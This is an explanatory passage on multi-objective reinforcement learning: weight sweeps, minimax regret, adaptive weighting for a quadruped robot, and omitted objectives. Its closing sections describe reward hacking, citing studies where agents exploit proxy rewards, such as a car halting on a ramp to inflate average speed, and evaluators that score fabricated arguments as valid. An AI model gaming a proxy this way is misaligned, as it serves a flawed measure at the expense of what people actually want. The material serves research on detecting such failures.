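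A flat curve can mean that the network isn't using the weights or that the same behaviour is best at every weighting. To tell which, the analyst can train a few specialists, each with its own fixed weights, spaced widely apart. If the specialists behave differently from one another but the single network behaves the same at all those weightings, it isn't using the weights. If the specialists also behave alike, the task itself may be insensitive to the weights. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes 11 such specialists for bus priority at traffic signals, with bus weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

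This comparison is fair only if the specialists have finished training. In *PROMO* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, the specialist for accurate tracking learned to stay upright for a full episode in 400 to 500 training steps. The specialist for low effort needed 1,700 to 1,900, because minimising effort gives a robot little guidance on how to walk. Stopping both after 1,000 steps would mean comparing a trained policy with a half-trained one.

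The acceptability test then checks every limit at weightings throughout the plausible range, including its ends. The walking methods of Huang and colleagues had average fall rates of 7.4% to 8.4% in one simulator, but the robot could still fall much more often at some weightings.

### Why the sweep doesn't predict retraining

Results from sweeping one network may not match the behavior of a policy that a supplier later trains with fixed weights, because the single network divided its training among all weightings. Alegre and colleagues found that a policy trained the ordinary way with equal weights learned faster than their weight-conditioned network and reached a somewhat higher total reward. They expect longer training to narrow the gap.

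Ambadkar and colleagues, however, found that their single network achieved better trade-offs than methods that train many separate policies when the amount of simulated experience was fixed. Sharing what it learns across weightings can evidently help a network as well as hinder it.

The results also depend on when the training calculation combines the objectives. In one simulator, with the same weights and reward terms, Huang and colleagues found that combining the rewards at the start gave nearly three times the hypervolume of combining the advantages later, and almost twice the score on the basic walking task. In the other simulator, combining the advantages gave the higher hypervolume.

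A single network can also blur the switching points. Its action probabilities usually change continuously with its inputs, so around w = 0.25 it may mix A and B, where separately trained policies would follow one or the other. A steep change in the network's output can also look like a switching point when it is only an artifact of the network's approximation.

### Controllers that change their own weights

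Sometimes no fixed weighting suits a whole task. To make a robot perform a double pirouette, Alegre and colleagues weighted velocity heavily at the start, so that the robot would spin fast enough, and smoothness heavily near the end. They set these weights by hand, but a second network can also choose them while the robot is moving.

In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) used this approach for a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked boxes on a board without edges. They first trained a base policy with one weight for movement and one for keeping the boxes in place, both fixed during each training episode, as is usual. They then froze this policy and trained a second network, the adjuster, to reset the weights every 0.08 seconds using the robot's motion sensors. On one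 run over a steep slope, the payload weight was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 as it set off on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

With the adjuster, the physical robot succeeded in 85% of 80 trials, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with fixed weights. Changing the weights may not explain all of this advantage. In simulation, the adjuster succeeded in 69.9% of trials, while the best fixed weighting for each terrain and load, identified afterwards, succeeded in 73.8%. The adjuster's main benefit may be that nobody has to find those weightings in advance.

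A sweep of the base policy can't establish that the complete controller is safe. Namura and colleagues found that the policy often dropped the boxes when the payload weight stayed below 0.4, and the adjuster can choose any weight between 0 and 1. A dip below 0.4 that lasts only 0.08 seconds might do no harm, but a sequence of weights that are each acceptable on their own might cause a failure.

This can happen because a policy starts in the situation that the earlier weights created. Suppose the delivery vehicle approaches a bend under B, and the weights then change to select C. C earned its safety score of 85 on trips where it approached every bend at its own speed, so the score doesn't show whether C can slow down in time after taking over from B. A network with memory may also react late. When the controllability study switched the weights halfway through a game of Tetris, the agent changed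 its behaviour after a short delay, which the researchers attribute to its memory.

The analysis must therefore cover the sequences of weights that the controller can generate. Testing them all is impossible, since a 20-second run has 250 adjustments, and even ten possible weights at each would allow 10²⁵⁰ sequences. Engineers can instead set a minimum payload weight and a maximum change per adjustment, then search for the worst sequence within those bounds. The penalty that Namura and colleagues apply during training discourages abrupt changes but doesn't set a maximum. Engineers should also test the adjuster and base policy together, record the weights that occur, and check the resulting behaviour against the acceptability limits.

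The adjuster has fixed reward weights of its own, including 1.5 for following the commanded speed and 2.0 for keeping each box aligned. A sensitivity analysis should vary these weights too, retraining the adjuster each time. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole controller, because the adjuster needed 5,000 training iterations, compared with 130,000 for the base policy.

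## Choosing one policy that does well across the range

An operator who can't settle the weights may prefer one fixed policy to a network that changes its behaviour with them. Engineers can test a single policy thoroughly, and it keeps behaving the same way when someone revises the weights. The aim is to find a policy with low regret under every weighting in the plausible range, so engineers minimise regret during design as well as checking it afterwards.

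### Why the corners are enough

As before, let f(w) be the best achievable weighted score at weight vector w. The regret of policy π is

R(π, w) = f(w) − w · V(π).

The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret over the range is smallest.

A range contains infinitely many weightings, but if its edges are straight, only the corners matter. Call them u₁, …, uₖ. Every weighting in the range is a blend of the corners, w = t₁u₁ + … + tₖuₖ, where the shares t are non-negative and sum to 1. Because f is convex, f(w) is at most the same blend of the best scores at the corners. The policy's own score is linear in the weights, so it equals the blend of its scores there. Subtracting gives

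R(π, w) ≤ t₁R(π, u₁) + … + tₖR(π, uₖ) ≤ the largest of the R(π, uⱼ).

A policy's regret is therefore never higher inside the range than at the worst corner. To certify a policy, an analyst needs its value vector and the best achievable score at each corner. Finding those scores takes one exact optimisation per corner.

The number of corners is often small. An interval for two objectives has two corners. A complete ranking of five objectives has five: all the weight on the top objective, half each on the top two, and so on down to equal weights on all five. Separate intervals take more computation, because each extra free weight doubles the number of corners.

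The certificate fails if the optimisations are only approximate. Training can fall short of the best score but can't exceed it, so these errors make regret look too small. Suppose an analyst wants to certify policy B for w between 0.4 and 0.7, and the training run at 0.7 misses C and returns D. B's largest regret appears to be 0.4 points when it is really 4.5.

If every run is known to come within ε of the best score, adding ε to the calculated regret makes the certificate valid again. With deep reinforcement learning, nobody knows ε, so the calculated regret can rule out a policy but can't certify one.

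Engineers with an exact model of a small task can get around this. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, write the search for the best policy as a linear program over a function U, which assigns a number to each state and must satisfy

U(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′) for every state s and action a,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. Any U that meets these conditions is at least as high as the best achievable return from each state. Averaging it over the starting states gives an upper limit on f, even if the solver stopped early.

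The cyber-defence sweep by O'Driscoll and colleagues shows how much the error can matter. For access weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy trained at 0.6 has the lowest maximum regret of the 11 policies, at 191 points, and the next best has 481. But regret here is measured against the best scores from the same 11 runs, and the policy trained at equal weights scored more than 400 points below another run's policy at those weights. A similar shortfall at an access weight of 0.8 would make the 0.6 policy's true maximum regret about three times as large.

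### The best fixed policy for the delivery vehicle

For the range from 0.4 to 0.7, the regrets at the two ends are as follows.

| Policy | Regret at w = 0.4 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 21.2 | 4.1 | 21.2 |
| E | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The best single policy is E, but it does not rank first under any weighting, so a team that trains one policy per weighting and chooses among the results would never consider it.

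Here that mistake loses only 0.1 points, but the loss can be far larger. In the earlier example of three options worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), if every weighting is plausible, the largest regret is 0.51 for the balanced option and 1 for each of the others.

The gap between B and E is so small that a slight measurement error could reverse their order, even though the two policies differ by 12 points of speed and 7 of safety. An analyst should therefore report every policy close to the smallest figure, so that the operator can choose among them on other grounds.

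### Choosing at random

Randomising lowers the regret further. If the vehicle follows B with probability 4/7 and C otherwise, its expected regret is 6 × 3/7 = 2.57 at w = 0.4, and 4.5 × 4/7 = 2.57 at w = 0.7.

No other mixture does better. Suppose w is 0.4 with probability 3/7 and 0.7 with probability 4/7. The average weight is then 4/7, the switching point between B and C, where both score 74.29. A policy's expected score depends only on this average, so it can't exceed 74.29. The best achievable scores at the two ends average 76.86, so every policy, mixed or not, has an average regret of at least 2.57, and its largest regret can't be below its average. E's average regret is 3.71, so it is no longer useful once the vehicle may randomise.

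Whether random choice is acceptable in a safety setting depends partly on how much regret varies around its average. On a single trip at w = 0.4, the regret is either 0 or 6. If the manufacturer instead tosses the coin once per vehicle, some customers get C and have a regret of 6 on every trip. Averaging over trips makes sense for late parcels, because a fast trip can make up for a slow one, but safe trips cannot make up for a serious injury.

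The minimax regret rule can also mix in an unsafe policy. Between w = 0.2 and w = 0.4, the largest regret from using B alone is 2. Using A on one trip in four lowers this to 1.5. As with entropy regularisation, the average safety score (62.5) then meets the limit, although A's own score doesn't. Engineers should remove every policy that fails a limit before they look for a mixture.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also objects that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners. A fixed schedule partly answers this objection. If the vehicle makes the same number of similar trips every day, following B from Monday to Thursday and C from Friday to Sunday gives the same averages, and an inspector can tell in advance which policy is running.

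Another substitute is memory of the rewards already earned. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) describes an agent that has earned 10 on its first objective and nothing on its second, and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). An outcome's score is 0.8 times the lower total plus 0.2 times the higher. If the agent counts only future rewards, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. If it also counts what it has already earned, (0, 10) scores 10, because it brings both totals to 10, and (5, 5) scores 7.

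For the delivery vehicle, mixing B and C is defensible because both meet the safety limit. But it saves less than 2 points compared with E, and the operator has to test and maintain two policies instead of one.

### A game against an adversary

With only five policies, a table is enough to find the best one. When a controller has too many policies to list, the minimax regret policy can be computed directly, using the method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009). Their method handles a more general problem, in which the reward for every combination of state and action can be uncertain. A range of weights is a special case because each set of weights determines all the combined rewards.

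They describe the problem as a game. The designer picks a policy. An adversary then picks a reward function from the range, together with the best policy for it, so as to make the designer's loss as large as possible. The algorithm alternates between the two players:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the adversary's replies so far.
2. Find the reply that causes this policy the most regret.
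3. If that regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reply to the list and repeat.

On the delivery vehicle, starting from B, the game ends in the third round.

| Round | Designer's policy | Largest regret against known replies | Adversary's new reply | Actual largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none known | w = 0.7, policy C | 4.5 |
| 2 | C | 0 | w = 0.4, policy B | 6 |
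| 3 | B with probability 4/7, otherwise C | 2.57 | nothing worse | 2.57 |

The designer's step is a linear program. Regan and Boutilier represent a policy by x(s, a), the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a. The policy's expected return is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in x. Once the program has found x, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b), where the sum covers all available actions b.

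A policy recovered this way may randomise at every step, whereas the mixture above randomises once per trip. It can have the same value vector as the mixture and still combine parts of B and C within one trip. Testing B and C separately doesn't show how such a trip would go, so the engineers have to test the recovered policy too.

The adversary's step is the hard one. Regan and Boutilier tested random problems with ten states and five actions, which gives 50 separate rewards. If each reward has its own interval, the range has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. They searched it with a mixed-integer program, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, but this is practical only for small problems. A faster approximation estimated minimax regret with an average error well under 10%, but it can only underestimate regret, so it doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

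In later work, Regan and Boutilier cite a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, which means probably no algorithm is fast on every such problem. The difficulty comes from having a great many corners, so an analyst with three or four objectives can often avoid it. If there are few corners and the model is known, the analyst can find the best score at each corner with one ordinary optimisation, then find the policy with a single linear program.

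### Listing every policy that could be best

When there are too many corners, knowing which policies the adversary could use helps. The adversary always replies with a policy that is best for some reward function in the range. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call these policies nondominated. The term is narrower here than in Pareto dominance, and it excludes E.

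Their algorithm, πWitness, builds up the set as follows:

1. Pick any reward function in the range, find its best policy and put that policy in the set.
2. Take a policy from the set and change its action in one state, for one step only.
3. Use a linear program to look for a reward function under which this altered policy beats everything in the set.
4. If there is one, find the best policy for that reward function, add it to the set, and search again.
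5. Stop when no single change to any policy in the set leads to a new one.

The search can't stop too early, because a policy that isn't optimal for some reward function can always be improved for that function by changing its action in one state. If the set is incomplete, at least one such change will reveal a missing policy.

The size of the set of policies depends far more on how many reward numbers are unknown than on the number of states. When the reward depended on only two features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from 3.5 to 11. With 64 states, the set grew very quickly as the number of unknown reward numbers increased.

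| Unknown reward numbers | Average number of policies | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Oh and Kim found the same kind of set much faster by moving across the map of rewards. Each policy is best in a region with flat sides, so their algorithm crosses each side, finds the best policy in the neighbouring region and continues from there. Its running time grows linearly with the number of policies. They also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the map. On problems with an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, it brought the error in minimax regret below 5% in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. However, it collected 730 policies to do so, compared with 72 for πWitness.

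Judging by these figures, a small part of the set is often enough. In the 2010 experiments with 256 states, 500 policies brought the error below 2%. Finding them took under two hours, after which each regret calculation took less than half a second. Regan and Boutilier prove that if a partial set underestimates the best score by at most ε anywhere in the range, the chosen policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. The chosen policy minimises the calculated regret, which is never too high and is too low by at most ε, so the policy's largest regret is in fact within ε of the minimum.

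πWitness doesn't supply a value for ε. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, obtain one with an algorithm that works much like optimistic linear support. In tests on 20 random problems, 500 policies brought ε well below 1% of its starting value.

These guarantees assume a known model and exact solutions. A team that learns its policies can imitate the method by training a separate policy at each corner or by querying a weight-conditioned network, but then ε is no longer reliable.

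### Asking only the questions that matter

If the minimax regret is still too high, the remaining option is to learn more about the weights, and the regret calculation shows what to ask. For the vehicle, the adversary's two replies are B and C, which tie at w = 4/7, so the useful question for the operator is whether a point of safety is worth more than 4/3 points of speed. If it is, C is best throughout the remaining range, and if not, B is. Either answer brings the regret to zero, although the exact weight is still uncertain.

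Asking about the middle of the range is less efficient. If the operator says w is above 0.55, B and C both remain possible, and C could still have a regret of 0.75. The operator could also answer by choosing between B and C.

Regan and Boutilier automated this process in their first paper. Each question is whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current interval. They compared two ways of choosing the reward to ask about. The simpler one picks the reward with the widest interval. The regret-based one multiplies each interval's width by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, takes the action in the state that earns that reward, so it skips rewards that neither policy collects.

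On the random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the regret-based questions reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the intervals was still 68% of the original. Asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to 16%, but regret fell more slowly, so it mattered more which rewards the questions covered than how much total uncertainty they removed.

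In a second test, the controller divided computing resources between two servers. The task had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

In the third paper, Regan and Boutilier applied the method to a task similar to weighting objectives. The controller prompts a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands, or calls a caregiver. The reward combines finishing the task, making progress, avoiding delay and not being intrusive, and has 12 unknown numbers. Regan and Boutilier started the program with fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies to keep each regret calculation to a second or less. While waiting for an answer, the program removed policies that earlier answers had ruled out and added better ones.

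With this updating, the program found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, and 12 questions were enough to bring the upper limit on regret down to 20% of its starting value. With an unchanging list of policies, the limit took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and stopped falling at about 18%.

In the 2009 tests, a fixed reward function generated the answers, so they contained no mistakes. Real operators will sometimes contradict themselves, and the paper leaves noisy answers to future work. Mistakes near a switching point lower the weighted score only slightly. If the operator's true weight is 0.6 and a wrong answer leads to B, the weighted score is 1 point lower. However, the safety score is 70 instead of 85, which is another reason to check the acceptability limits separately.

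### Other worst-case rules

Like minimax regret, the maximin rule guards against the worst weighting. It chooses the policy whose lowest weighted score across the range of weights is highest. A third rule ignores weights and chooses the policy with the highest score on its worst objective.

| Policy | Largest regret, w from 0.4 to 0.7 | Worst weighted score, same range | Worst objective |
|---|---|---|---|
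| A | 22.5 | 55 | 40 |
| B | 4.5 | 73 | 70 |
| C | 6 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 21.2 | 54.8 | 30 |
| E | 4.4 | 71.6 | 68 |
| Choice | E | B | B |

Maximin has a practical advantage for learned controllers because it does not require knowing the best achievable scores. An analyst can confirm that B scores at least 73 throughout the range by evaluating B only at the two ends. Maximin is also easier to compute. Grand-Clément shows that when the possible rewards form a polytope (a region with flat sides), maximising the worst case is a linear program if the controller may randomise. For the vehicle, the solution uses B with probability 5/7, compared with 4/7 under minimax regret, and guarantees an average score of 74.29.

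But maximin depends on where each scale starts. Suppose the engineers add 100 to every speed score without changing the vehicle. Every policy now has its lowest score at w = 0.7, so maximin compares the policies only at that weight and selects C. Regret stays the same, because the policy's score and the best alternative's score rise by the same amount at each weight. Regan and Boutilier make a related argument for regret, which penalises a policy under a given reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function.

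Minimax regret has the opposite weakness, because its choice depends on which other policies are available. If C were unavailable, the best score at w = 0.7 would be E's 74.3. B's largest regret would then fall to 1.3, while E's would stay at 4.4, so the rule would choose B. It chooses E over B only because C is available, even though it does not choose C. Maximin chooses B whether or not C is available.

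Grand-Clément points out that a policy's score on its worst objective equals its lowest weighted score over all possible weightings, because that lowest score comes from putting all the weight on the worst objective. The worst-objective rule therefore treats every weighting as plausible, including one that gives safety no weight, even though it uses no explicit weights. It also depends on units, so halving the safety scores changes its choice from B to C. Finally, it can fail to rule out a plainly worse policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, policies worth (1, 1) and (1, 2) both count as optimal. Breaking ties by the highest total solves this last problem.

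The fairness score that Siddique and colleagues use lies between an ordinary weighted sum and the worst-objective rule. It sorts the objectives' values from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest. This is the same as taking the lowest weighted sum over every reordering of one set of weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B has the highest score, 73.

The convex coverage set is certain to contain a policy that is best by this score only if mixtures of policies count, though Siddique and colleagues claim that it always contains one. If three policies are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), the balanced one scores 0.49 and the others 0.3, but no weighting of the objectives makes it the best choice. A coin toss between the other two averages 0.5 on each objective and scores slightly higher than the balanced policy.

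They trained three deep RL algorithms to maximise this fairness score on tasks with two, three and seven objectives. The version that combined memory with random choice scored highest in all three tasks, averaged over five seeds. One task was to protect sea otters and the abalone they eat, where treating the objectives alike seems reasonable. Equal treatment is harder to defend for the vehicle, because swapping the values for speed and safety wouldn't change the score.

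A worst-case policy can also depend on where the controller starts. When the reward is fixed, one policy can be optimal from every starting state, but Grand-Clément gives an example in which this fails once the reward is uncertain. In one state, the controller can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a risky one with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. If it always starts there, it should choose the safe action. If it is equally likely to start there or in a second state, where the reward is lowest when the risky action's reward is highest, it should choose the risky action half the time as a hedge. An operator who opens a second depot might therefore have to recompute a policy that was robust for the first.

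Minimax regret compares losses under different weightings, so the losses must be in a common unit. So far the unit has been a point of weighted score, with weights that sum to 1. But the operator could just as well measure each loss by how many points of speed or safety would make up for it. Dividing the regret by the weight on speed, 1 − w, gives points of speed, and dividing it by the weight on safety, w, gives points of safety.

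| Unit of regret | Largest regret of B | Largest regret of C | Largest regret of E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 4.5 | 6 | 4.4 | E |
| Points of speed | 15 | 10 | 10.7 | C |
| Points of safety | 6.4 | 15 | 11 | B |

Every row uses the same policies and the same range, and all three units rank the policies identically under any single weighting. The units differ only in how a loss under one weighting compares with a loss under another, and neither the model nor the training data can be used to determine which comparison is right. The analyst should choose the unit before seeing the results, explain the choice, and report whether another unit would have changed which policy was chosen.

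## Errors that changing the weights cannot reveal

Every calculation so far has taken the speed and safety scores as given and added them up. A controller can pass all of those tests and still be a poor choice, because changing the weights does not correct a missing objective, a score that measures the wrong thing, or the use of a weighted sum when the objectives should be combined another way.

### A missing objective

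Suppose the operator forgot to ask how well the delivery vehicle serves customers who use wheelchairs. Policy B scores 10 on wheelchair access and the other four policies score 80. At w = 0.4, B had looked stable. It leads E, the runner-up, by 76 to 71.6, and the nearest switching point is 0.15 away. Now give access a weight of a, and divide the remaining 1 − a between speed and safety in the old ratio. B and E tie when

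76(1 − a) + 10a = 71.6(1 − a) + 80a,

which gives a = 4.4/74.4, or 5.9%. A weight of about 6% on access is therefore enough for E to overtake B. In terms of exchange rates, B loses as soon as a point of access is worth more than about a tenth of a point of speed.

The same calculation works for any rival policy. If the chosen policy leads by g points and the rival is Δ points better on the missing objective, they tie when that objective has a weight of g/(g + Δ). An operator who suspects that an objective is missing can measure it on the policies already trained and calculate how much weight it would need to change the choice.

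The original sweep could not find this problem because it kept the weight on access at zero. With three objectives, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, and moving w from 0 to 1 covers only one edge. The sweep would not have found the replacement, E, either, because E is not best at any weighting of speed and safety. A team with only A, C and D as alternatives to B would find that A and C both overtake B at an access weight of 7.9%, and that A fails the safety limit. Retraining with access included might also produce a policy better than any of the five.

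Omitting an objective is sometimes harmless. As with comfort earlier, access can't affect the choice if every policy scores the same on it. If access always rises and falls in proportion to safety, a weight on access acts like extra weight on safety, and the sweep already covers it. But the analyst can't know that either condition holds without measuring access.

More care won't prevent every omission from a reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts, which rarely cover every circumstance because the people who write them fail to foresee some and find others too costly to specify. Engineers also can't yet implement some rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a perfect specification is routinely impossible, so designers should plan for a gap between the reward and what people want.

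### When an omission has to do harm

How much damage an omission does depends on whether the missing objective competes with the listed ones for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a world in which a person cares about L attributes and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. A resource limit applies to all of them together, so lowering any one frees resources for the others, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. Their argument then takes four steps:

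1. Suppose the robot settles in a state where an omitted attribute is above its minimum.
2. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, which frees resources and costs it nothing under its own objective.
3. It could spend those resources on a listed attribute and raise its objective.
4. The original state was therefore not the best one, so the robot can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

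This holds for any continuous objective that increases with each listed attribute, including a weighted sum with any positive weights. An analyst who varied those weights would find the omitted attributes at their minimum every time.

A second theorem shows that the person's utility ends up below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume here that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set.)

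The "arbitrarily bad" result holds only if making an omitted attribute worse keeps freeing resources. The accompanying example of a content recommender does not meet this condition. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Under this limit, an attribute at zero uses no resources, and pushing it below zero frees none. A recommender that maximises only revenue and engagement therefore sets each of those to 7.07 and the other two to zero, for a total utility of 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with every attribute at 5, so the loss is serious but limited.

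In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to any real RL problem. Another objected to one proposed remedy, making the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, because if the attribute were the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting it. A second remedy is to keep updating the objective to list what the person currently cares about most, but the reviewer doubted that designers could know this. The theorems identify a real mechanism but don't show how often it operates. In the delivery example, four of the five policies serve wheelchair users well although nobody specified this.

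Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a much broader claim. They argue that virtually any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, and that this applies to any objective produced by "modern industrial AI development pipelines". Their theorem sets a minimum on how much information, in bits, the agent's reward must carry about the true reward if performance is to stay above a safety threshold V:

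information ≥ K / p, where K = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)).

Here ε is roughly the performance expected from maximising an arbitrary reward. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these averages.

If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, K is 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent maintaining the software of an energy grid might need a contingency plan of millions or billions of outcomes. If p is accordingly one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot to collect from yes-or-no comparisons, which provide at most one bit each, but it is far less than the millions or billions of terabytes that they call prohibitive. They reach the larger figure by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify a single outcome, whereas K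 depends on how rare safe outcomes are. For K to reach one terabyte with V at 0.5, ε would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward into cells, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But if a cell contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of one in a billion, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 billion bits to less than 4. Real tasks presumably lie between these extremes. If the minimum is low, this theorem doesn't show that a safe objective is hard to write, though it may still be hard.

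The theorem also uses "catastrophe" in a special sense, to mean any performance below the threshold, which can be as high as the best result available without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. The agent in the theorem knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward exactly, whereas Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a trained system with frozen parameters doesn't explicitly do this once deployed. Their claim about every industrial objective therefore goes further than their proof. A weaker point applies to weights. Choosing one of the 1,001 weightings in a five-objective grid conveys less than 10 bits of information, so if designers have left out much of what people want, no choice of weights can supply it.

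### A poor proxy

Designers often replace what they want with something easier to measure, called a proxy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared this error with wrong weights in four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and evaluated the agents with the reward they had designated as true. They also varied the size of the networks by two to four orders of magnitude to see whether more capable agents exploited the flaws more.

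| Task | Flaw in the training reward | Kind of flaw | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty on health costs too small | Weight | No | No |
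| COVID | Political cost ignored | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

One of the four misweighted rewards led to misalignment, compared with four of the five that had a wrong measure or scope. The flaw involving political cost is a missing objective, although Pan and colleagues classify it as a wrong measure.

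The traffic task shows why changing the weights can't correct a badly chosen measure. An automated car has to merge onto a busy highway, and the designer wants short commutes but rewards a high average speed. Suppose ten cars are already on the highway, and all eleven would travel at 22 metres per second if the automated car merged. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other ten travel at 25 and the average rises to 22.7, but the people in the stopped car never arrive. Stopping also avoids the reward's penalty for acceleration. In this example, stopping scores higher under any weighting of average speed and smoothness, so a sweep of the weights would probably show the same behaviour throughout.

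Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car instead, and the true reward dropped sharply. In the COVID task, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. But imposing restrictions before people see much illness may provoke unrest, which the training reward left out. Unlike the jumps caused by changing the weights, these shifts came from increasing the size of the network, so engineers have to repeat the sweep when they move to a larger model.

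The insulin result changed gradually and is more debatable. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment cost more overall. They count this as misalignment because they judge it as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would. A patient who cared mainly about health would prefer the larger network.

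The table and the text appear inconsistent on Riverraid. The table lists no harm from putting too little weight on smooth movement, but according to the text, longer training on this reward eventually lowered the true reward. This is probably because the table covers the main experiment, which increased network size, while training time was tested separately. If harm from longer training counts as well, two of the four misweighted rewards caused harm.

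### How far nine cases generalise

One failure in four cases with wrong weights, against four in five with wrong measures, is weak evidence that wrong weights are safer. If the kind of flaw made no difference, distributing the five failures randomly among the nine cases would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about 17% of the time. Counting Riverraid as a failure raises that chance to 40%. Pan and colleagues also built the cases by hand, and the outcome depends on how wrong they made each weight. An even smaller penalty on acceleration might have caused harm.

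Wrong weights did produce some bad driving policies. To test ways of detecting misbehaviour, one of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. With misweighted rewards, 7 of 10 policies were problematic in one traffic network and 9 of 12 in another. These labels are relative, so they don't contradict the table, but the study doesn't show that weights rarely matter.

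Later work has reused the tasks more often than it has repeated the comparison. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used the traffic, COVID and insulin tasks and added a language-model task and a small grid world. They built a natural starting policy for each of the five tasks, and each proxy was correlated with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Optimising the proxy still led to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. Pan and colleagues had also found positive correlations in most of their cases, with average speed in the merging task as the exception.

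As with the racing-game rewards, agreement with the real goal on recorded data doesn't validate a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual behaviour, which the evaluator scores less reliably because it had little training data on it. The survey also notes that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and changing the weight on that score can't separate them. A better check is to train against the proxy and then measure the resulting behaviour independently, for example by recording each passenger's actual journey time.

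Pan and colleagues tested whether software could detect problematic policies instead, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector that did best on the COVID task scored 88% there, but only 57% on the traffic task with restricted monitoring. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

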